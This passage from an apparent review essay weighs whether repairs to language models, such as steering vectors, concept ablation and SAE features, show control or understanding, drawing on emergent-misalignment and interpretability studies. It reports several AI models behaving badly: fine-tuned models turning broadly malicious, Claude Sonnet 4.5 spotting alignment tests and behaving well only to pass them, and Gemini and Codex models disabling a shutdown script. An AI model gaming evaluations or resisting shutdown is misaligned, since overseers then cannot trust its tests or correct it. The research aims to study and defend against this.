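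*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o before and after such training. The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features and 44 questions that tend to draw out misaligned answers. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, then selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The strongest of the ten, which they named the "toxic persona", activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

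The steering worked in both directions, but the order of work differed from SHIFT's. Wang and colleagues interpreted the ten features after selecting them by their effects, so the steering's success doesn't test the label "toxic persona". The main scores also come from the same 44 questions they used to select the features. On its own, the steering is evidence that the features can control the model's behavior, but of little more.

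The researchers have better evidence for their diagnosis. In their account, the model learns many personas from its original training text, including bad ones. Bad advice is more probable coming from a bad persona, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that persona and brings out its other behaviour too. If so, turning up the toxic persona feature in the original model should make the bad advice more probable without any fine-tuning. When they did this, the model's loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

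The details of the misbehaviour fit the account less well. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, which no single feature reproduced. Models other than GPT-4o also vary in how they misbehave. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets and found that the mixture could differ greatly even when the overall rates were similar. A repair that lowers the overall rate could therefore leave one kind unchanged.

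Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested four open-weight models and chose features by meaning before steering with them. They fine-tuned each model on good and on harmful advice from the same field and listed the features whose activation differed most. From the features' descriptions, they picked 126 that seemed relevant, such as those concerning manipulation, sarcasm or requests to play an unrestricted character. Of these, 25 produced coherent misalignment in a healthy model. As a control, they also steered with 50 random features per model from the same list. In the three models for which they give averages, the highest misalignment rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the chosen ones. A feature's meaning therefore helps to predict its effect, although about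 four in five of the chosen features did not produce coherent misalignment.

Turning up one feature of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, raised misalignment to 62%, compared with the 35% that harmful fine-tuning had produced. To test whether fine-tuning causes misalignment by turning this feature up, researchers should turn it up by the same amount as fine-tuning does and check whether misalignment comes out near 35%. A larger increase goes beyond what the explanation predicts. It shows how far the feature can push the model, which may be further than training ever does. Across all four models, how much fine-tuning had changed a feature did not predict how well steering with it worked.

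Removing misalignment was easier than inducing it, but the results are harder to interpret. Strengthening a Llama feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 55 out of 240 to 4. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut them from 66 to 3, but few people would conclude that a lack of politeness had caused the misalignment. The features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to remove it across subjects. Vetter and colleagues describe a random control only for inducing misalignment, so it is unclear how often an arbitrary feature would suppress it. Inducing a coherent fault looks like the harder test, because few disturbances make a polite assistant give fluent, malicious answers.

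*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also checks whether a repair is specific. In three misaligned models, the experimenters replaced the contributions of selected attention heads with those from the original model. This reduced misalignment more than replacing random heads in the same layers did. They then made the same replacement in a model fine-tuned on harmless medical data, and its average preference between paired answers hardly changed, from −0.151 to −0.147. The replacement also changed no misaligned model's score on 30 mathematics questions by more than one. Both checks are small, with ten answer pairs in the first, but they test what else the edit changes, which is the question Alice's account failed on.

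### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies an explanation during training. Researchers find candidate directions with an SAE or with principal component analysis, which finds the main axes along which data vary. They judge what each direction means and select those for a concept they don't want the model to rely on. During fine-tuning, they remove these directions from the residual stream so that the model cannot reduce its loss by using them. If the concept causes training on a narrow task to produce broad misbehaviour, the model should still learn the task without misbehaving elsewhere.

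In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The fine-tuning teaches the narrow behavior of writing insecure code, which the model did 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
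|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With principal components, CAFT removed seven eighths of the misalignment and kept 83% of what fine-tuning had added to the narrow skill. With SAE features, it kept 88% of that gain but removed only 40% of the misalignment. These results support the claim that CAFT can control what a model learns, and they lend some support to the diagnosis that fine-tuning spread the misbehaviour through the blocked concept.

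GRASP weakens the second inference, because it achieves more without anyone knowing what the concept is. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and extracts the strongest single pattern, uvᵀ, from the change in each weight matrix. It then discards that training and starts again, subtracting the pattern from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

GRASP's success suggests that a few coherent patterns in the weights account for most of the misalignment, which is a form of localisation. But if a method with no labels prevents the fault, CAFT's success is little evidence that people labelled its directions correctly. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' main results also lack a control with random patterns. When they applied their gradient method to a direction derived from labelled answers, misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two, so that direction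 was evidently not the only route to misalignment.

The size of the fault depends on how researchers measure it. The 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning excludes incoherent answers, and including them raises it to 59.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour and at first saw rapid recoveries, but these largely disappeared after controlling for answer length. An apparent repair can therefore be a change of style that happens to affect the score.

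The most demanding test of a persona explanation so far both prevents misalignment and induces it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, preceded once by a description of the speaker as reckless and once by a description of the speaker as cautious. Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from the differences between the model's internal states and saved them before training any misaligned model. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice then produced 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing the persona directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment step by step from zero to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

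The directions passed the tests of predicting in advance and working both ways, with random controls for each, but they failed on specificity. Nadaf had required the model to keep its narrow skill, giving bad advice in the subject it was trained on, to within 5 points, but its score for that skill fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad adviser. If so, it doesn't explain why narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. The scores can't show whether this happened, because Nadaf used the same alignment scale to measure both the narrow skill and the broad misbehaviour.

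The evidence for localisation also covers only one stage of the process. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misalignment, so they seem necessary for the fault to develop but account for perhaps a third of it afterwards. Subtracting them from the gradients but not the activations made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the change. The directions that matter in a model's activations may differ from those along which training changes its weights. GRASP succeeded with gradients because it takes its patterns from the weight changes.

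Removing a direction and pushing against it can have opposite effects. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model while steering it away from a persona direction by subtracting that direction. According to Nadaf's account, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of equal length lowered it. They think the subtraction pushed the model's position along the direction below zero and training then compensated. Someone who knew only that this direction carries misalignment would have expected misalignment to fall, though each condition was run only once.

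## The case that repair shows control, not explanation

GRASP prevented emergent misalignment without anyone knowing which concept to block. If a repair can succeed without an explanation of the mechanism, it can also succeed with a false one. Those who think repair shows only control accept that SHIFT, CAFT and the persona experiments changed their models. They object to the argument that often follows, which is that a right explanation would make the repair work, so a working repair shows that the explanation is right.

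It is invalid to infer that an explanation is correct because it predicted a successful repair. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent. A doctor who believed that headaches come from a shortage of aspirin would correctly predict that aspirin relieves them, but the belief would still be false.

Few researchers would defend the argument in that form. They would say that a successful repair makes the explanation more probable. It does, but the increase can be tiny. Suppose that ten incompatible explanations each start with a probability of 10%, and that each implies with certainty either that the repair will work or that it will fail. If only one implies success, a working repair rules out the other nine. If five do, each of the five rises to 20%, and if nine do, each rises to about 11%. Repeating the repair on a thousand more prompts doesn't change these probabilities if the remaining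 explanations all imply success there too. Sceptics think that interpretability is usually close to the last case, in which nearly all the competing explanations imply that the repair will work.

### A chip without a Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early video game console used a nearly identical one. In a simulation of all the 6502's 3,510 transistors, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

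Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of these 385 are specifically responsible for Donkey Kong, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. A neuroscientist who found that damage to one brain area abolished one ability might reason the same way and say that the area is responsible for that ability.

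The false conclusion would pass some demanding tests. Anyone can repeat the result, and it looks specific because the other two games still start. But three games are a small sample of what a processor can do, and a fourth that needed the same operation at start-up would fail too.

The same goes for repair. Suppose that an old console can't start Donkey Kong because one of these transistors has burnt out. An engineer can correctly diagnose the fault and restore the game by replacing the transistor, even if she wrongly believes that the transistor stores Donkey Kong. Pasting in attention from a correct run, as Sandoval did, likewise requires no knowledge of what the replaced part computes. Jonas and Kording describe a stricter standard, by which we understand a part once we can specify its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them well enough to build a synthetic replacement.

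Correctly locating a function can still leave its mechanism unknown. In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and finds that those with display faults all have damage to the video card. Unlike the Donkey Kong transistor, the video card is specialised for the function lost when it is damaged, but the neuropsychologist still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

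The chip is an imperfect analogy for a language model, because training may produce parts that specialise in one behaviour. Researchers also look for features because they expect them to be more meaningful units than single neurons. Jonas and Kording think their experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, so that damage affected only that operation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to this by choosing prompts that differ in one respect. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt interventions on parts in general, but more reason to doubt that a part explains a broad behaviour, such as playing a game or being misaligned, just because it affects that behaviour.

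### Counting the explanations that fit

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large model's behaviour, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

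The researchers found several sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single sub-network. They also tested two incompatible candidate algorithms by swapping internal states between inputs. Each algorithm scored perfectly at several locations in the network, so even this test couldn't distinguish between them.

An explanation of a language model has to fit far more behaviour than an explanation of a network that computes XOR, which should rule out more rival explanations. But a language model also has far more parts that rivals could be built from, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

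Steering has a similar problem, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose that adding a small vector v to the activations changes some score by g·v, where g records how sensitive the score is to each coordinate. Take any vector w at right angles to g, so that g·w = 0. Then

g·(v + w) = g·v + g·w = g·v,

so v + w changes the score exactly as much as v does. With 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the possible choices of w fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general version of this argument and reports that the problem persists across models, traits and ways of extracting the vector.

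A random-direction control doesn't reveal that many other directions work almost as well as v. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is nearly at right angles to g, so it has little effect by itself, and researchers conclude that v is special. But if they add a random vector of the same length to v, they get a direction about 45 degrees away that works almost as well. The control is therefore good evidence that v contains something that matters, but poor evidence that the model uses v, rather than one of countless other directions, to represent a concept.

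### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analyses, they found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many interpretability methods have the same fault. Probes, SAEs, circuit searches and other methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and compute

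p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal states of BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The word vectors already contain much of the information about parts of speech, and random layers pass it on.

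These experiments only read information from a network, so they don't show that repair is unreliable. An explanation that came from noise would seldom tell anyone how to fix a real fault. If anything, the salmon example supports testing explanations through repair, since it shows that a plausible label is weak evidence without such a test.

It also suggests a control for repairs that start with a search. The blog post on Gemma-2-2B-IT describes a search for neurons that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Someone could shuffle the labels marking which answers are wrong, rerun the search and ablate the neurons it finds. If that improved accuracy on new questions as much as the original repair did, the original search would have found nothing specific to the error.

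### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues describe the gap between control and explanation using a three-rung "ladder" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is correlation. For example, a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse. The second rung is intervention, such as showing that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The third rung concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the model would have refused this harmful request if the activations had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself establish a claim on a higher one. A repair's average success rate is second-rung evidence, so it is not enough to show that the model failed on a particular prompt because of particular neurons, which is a third-rung claim.

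The third rung is easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only certain activations, while a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Comparing the two runs shows what the model would have done if those activations had been different, but not whether they are the mechanism behind refusal.

Joshi and colleagues' estimate that about half of published claims can be read too strongly is fairly uncertain. Language models classified the claims, and the main one, Claude Opus 4.5, found a gap between claim and method in 53.5% of cases. That figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as mere names, and it was 41.9% when the same model repeated the classification through an automated pipeline.

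As a remedy, Lin and Liu (2026) recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would support a causal claim. Economists normally do this when they claim that a policy caused an outcome, so that others can challenge the assumptions. None of the ten interpretability papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score, such as a large patching effect, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part. The other two kept the score and the claim separate, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

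Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. However, they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found one in the body of a paper. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed. The first audit is better evidence because it searched the main text, but it had one coder and a deliberately chosen sample. It shows that well-known papers omit these statements, but it doesn't show how often the field does so or whether the papers' conclusions are wrong.

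Under the norm that Lin and Liu propose, authors would:

- state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions it needs, with reasons to believe each one;
- test each core assumption, or say what result would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu apply the norm to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Under the norm, its discoverers would have had to state three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate other routes, and that the difference between the two names' logits measures the behaviour well. Later researchers challenged the second assumption by showing that patching can work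 through a dormant pathway.

Transluce partly met this standard without a formal section by listing three other interpretations of its Bible-verse result. But it didn't say which result would make it abandon the Bible-verse explanation. One such result could be an equally high error rate on numbers that can't be verses or dates.

Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate. Authors can also avoid the norm by dropping causal words while leaving readers with the same impression.

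### What a confidence interval covers

Even the limited claim that an intervention works is incomplete until researchers say on which inputs and under which interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes both part of the definition. The quantity to estimate is

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

the average score Y when inputs X and interventions I come from stated distributions. For patching, the score is the share of lost performance that the patch restores, (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted), limited to between 0 and 1. Here g is a measure of behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. In these terms, Sandoval's confidence interval describes a distribution with a single prompt in it.

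Checking results as they arrive and stopping when they look good makes an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers look. The simplest kind is wider as a result, extending about 0.07 either side of the estimate after 2,000 runs, compared with 0.03 for an interval that requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance. Another kind, which narrows when the scores vary little, extended about 0.005 either side in the GPT-2 experiments.

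Those experiments tested five versions of the circuit for the Mary and John task, with between 3 and 13 attention heads. All five restored 96–97% of the lost performance on average. The narrower method needed only 102 to 118 runs to certify that each restored at least 90%. We can therefore be very confident that each set of heads restores the behaviour, but still not know which heads the model normally relies on. Asiaee says that the method estimates an effect but doesn't identify the causal structure behind it.

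The choice of interventions can also change the result. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When the test swapped each remaining unit's state with a probability of 10%, the reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Testing at only one of these settings could therefore make the same simplification look excellent or poor.

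### Which rivals a repair excludes

The logical objection, that success never proves an explanation, applies to every experiment. Astronomers found Neptune close to where Newton's laws implied it would be. That didn't rule out every other theory of gravity, and Einstein's later replaced Newton's. But the discovery was still good evidence for Newton's theory, because most rival ideas gave no reason to look in that part of the sky. Defenders of repair can accept the objection and ask which rival explanations a particular success rules out.

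*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small example that shows how this can work. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Someone who ablates B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour, and someone who ablates A finds the same for B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. Setting the nodes by hand does help:

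| Input and intervention | Actual output | If only A matters | If only B matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 rules out "only B", and setting B to 1 rules out "only A". Two successful interventions that seem to support competing explanations can therefore together support a third. But suppose the network also had a node C that could turn the output to 1 but always stayed at 0 during ordinary computation. Setting C to 1 would also turn the output to 1, just as clamping neuron N worked in the Colosseum example. To learn that C plays no part in the ordinary computation, researchers have to observe it without intervening.

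Researchers can also rule out rival explanations in real models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines function vectors, which are directions that researchers extract from examples of a task and add to a model's activations to make it perform that task. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. This rules out the explanation that adding any vector of that length would work, though the second model tested was less selective. The experimenters then changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed tied to the old label. This counts against the explanation that the vector carries an abstract signal for the correct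 answer.

SAE repairs face a more mundane rival. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so if researchers switch off a feature and insert the rebuilt activations, an improvement may come from whatever the SAE lost. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe an edit that avoids this:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

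where z and z′ are the feature strengths before and after the change and the columns of D are the features' directions. The edit adds only the intended change to the original activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature has a role in a mechanism. For stronger evidence they want further checks, including tests of alternative pathways.

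Researchers can also use an explanation to predict the steps before the model's answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Because researchers can read every activation, they could predict how a repair will change later layers before they run it, then check the result. Many false explanations that get the answer right would fail this test, though the XOR experiments show that more than one explanation might pass.

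This reply largely answers the objection that the inference is invalid, but how much of the objection remains depends on the repair. It is close to decisive against Sandoval's claim that even-numbered heads compare numbers, because that repair is consistent with almost any account of how the model compares them. It is much weaker against the claim that SHIFT removed the features through which its classifier used gender, because the repair held up when Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier.

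The reply is less convincing when nobody knows what the rival explanations are. The two-node example has only four possible circuits, including the empty one, and we knew in advance which interventions would distinguish them. Twenty components have more than a million possible subsets, and a large model may have backup routes that operate only in some contexts. Researchers can't design a test against a route they haven't thought of, and ruling out many rivals gives them little idea of how many remain. When several explanations still fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, as in "either pathway suffices", instead of choosing one.

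## The case for judging repairs by results alone

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They could still compare it with other painkillers during that time. The pragmatic view treats repairs to language models the same way. A repair is worth having if it removes a fault more reliably, with less effort or with less damage than the alternatives, and nobody has to decide first which explanation is true.

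Supporters of this view don't need a successful repair to prove an explanation, so the objection that it doesn't prove one doesn't count against them. Their own standard is still hard to meet, because a repair may outperform a random control and still not be worth using if a one-sentence instruction to the model works better.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering after disappointing progress. One obstacle was self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts compensate, so the ablation gives a misleading picture of what that part does.

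The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for an aim nobody can test yet. For example, researchers who want to find hidden goals in future systems can train a model to have a particular goal and check whether colleagues who haven't been told the goal can discover it. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when these fail.

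Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Anthropic's alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a steering vector for the model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind says the researchers' understanding of the model is highly incomplete and classifies the project as a use of model internals, not as interpretability.

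In another example, researchers repaired a model's behaviour without needing access to its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

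The added instruction was a repair that also tested whether confusion caused Gemini's behaviour. If Gemini had been resisting shutdown in order to keep running, it would have had the same reason to ignore the clearer instruction. But Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this wording, so confusion may explain Gemini's behaviour but not that of the Codex models.

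### Whether understanding carries over

Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full reverse-engineering is still worth pursuing. Gao compares a repair that works for unknown reasons to fixing broken software by toggling vaguely relevant settings until it runs again. Such a fix can stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. Someone who knows why a repair works can better predict which changes to the model would break it, which matters because the most dangerous future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

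Gao also argues that understanding speeds up diagnosis. A programmer who prints a few values from a faulty program learns a little from each run, whereas one who uses a debugger may notice several wrong assumptions at once. The advantage is largest when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be well behaved or only pretending to be.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of mechanisms can carry over to other architectures. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that the discovery of induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. A list of neurons to switch off in one transformer would not have helped the designers of a different architecture. However, this example is about designing new models, so it doesn't show that repairs based on explanations last longer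 than other repairs.

Full understanding is also a long way off. As evidence of progress, Gao compares recent work with a circuit published in 2022 for completing the sentence about Mary and John. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did so in new models that they had trained to be easier to interpret. Gao accepts that every current technique still scores zero on the strongest available measures of explanation quality. For now, people repairing a large model have to choose between a partial explanation and none.

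One reader of Gao's post doubted that a person could hold all the relevant detail of such a model in mind, because answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could invalidate the answer. But Gao's case doesn't depend on certainty. If a partial explanation makes failures easier to anticipate, it has some of the value Gao describes.

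The pragmatic approach has a different weakness. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a proxy task and miss strategic deception. Google DeepMind gives this example itself and tells researchers to keep checking whether the task still tracks the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) doubts that researchers can keep evaluating both understanding and intervention, arguing that intervention, which can be measured, will crowd out understanding. Researchers may then stop looking for the knowledge they need to recognize when their proxy has become misleading.

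### A test with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had already tested a small version of the claim that understanding carries over. In a 2025 study, they trained probes to detect harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B model. Some requests included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. They tested the probes on different jailbreaks from those used in training.

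An ordinary linear probe uses every coordinate of the model's activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should, in theory, keep to the important concepts and do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The opposite happened:

- Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar prompts.
- Probes with a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data.
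- Probes with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had evidently discarded information about harmful intent. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or the model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of concepts, too many for a handful of features to capture, though a probe can combine them.

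The experiment concerns detection, but a repair that depends on detecting harmful intent would have the same problem. The experiment is less relevant to Gao's claim, which is about much fuller explanations than a list of SAE features.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have helped the ordinary probes too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could identify spurious correlations and poor data about as well. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs for exploring failures that nobody yet understands.

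### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering methods. It tested how well each method could make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. For each of two layers in each model, it used 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. Trained methods other than SAEs learned from up to 144 synthetic examples per concept.

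GPT-4o mini, another language model, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency scores 1.5. This penalises a method that inserts the concept by wrecking the answer.

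Wu and colleagues separately tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. They measured the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows averages over both models and both layers.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
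| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE features. Even subtracting one average activation from another, which requires examples of the concept but no account of the model's parts, scored higher on average than the SAE features. However, it outperformed them on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to prompting on the smaller model. On the larger one, it scored 0.63 and 0.40 at the two layers, against about 1.07 for prompting.

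The gap between detection and steering is more relevant than the ranking to what a repair reveals. Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. So a direction that indicates when a concept is present won't necessarily make the model write about it. If steering with a feature fails, that is weak evidence that the feature doesn't represent its concept. Good detection is also only weak evidence that a feature will be useful for repair.

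The benchmark has two limits. First, the SAE labels were often shallow, describing particular words instead of broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor result to these labels. Second, the models had no fault to repair. The task was to add a topic to an answer, which suits prompting because developers train chat models to follow instructions. A prompt may do less well if the fault is that the model ignores instructions or behaves differently under test.

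### Different edits, the same topic

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found a similar ranking with a different set of methods. They tried to make four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, mention ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts that each topic could plausibly fit, and measured how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text remained.

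The best interpretability methods were the logit lens and its variant, the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an internal state to see which words score highest. Bhalla and colleagues ran it in reverse, raising the score of "yoga" and converting the result back into an internal state. These methods produced the topic about 50–60% of the time while keeping coherence close to that of the unmodified model. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence. It also generally did better on religious language, gendered language and French, where SAE steering often caused severe repetition.

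Some of the failures revealed mistaken labels. One SAE feature labelled as references to coffee turned out to respond to beans, including coffee beans, so strengthening it only sometimes made the model mention coffee. This supports the view that trying to control a model can test an explanation of it, even when the control isn't worth using.

The successes were harder to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions in which different methods moved the activations for the same topic, such as yoga. SAE edits were nearly at right angles to logit lens edits, even when both succeeded. If each success showed that the method had found the model's representation of yoga, the model would need at least two unrelated ones. It may have them, since Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs and probes tend to capture information about the text so far, while the lenses capture information about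 the next word. But a successful edit doesn't show which kind of information it changed.

### Did later methods close the gap?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs because of poor labels. They replaced labels written by a language model with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B was active in each post, then looked for the tag whose posts the feature picked out best. They removed rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

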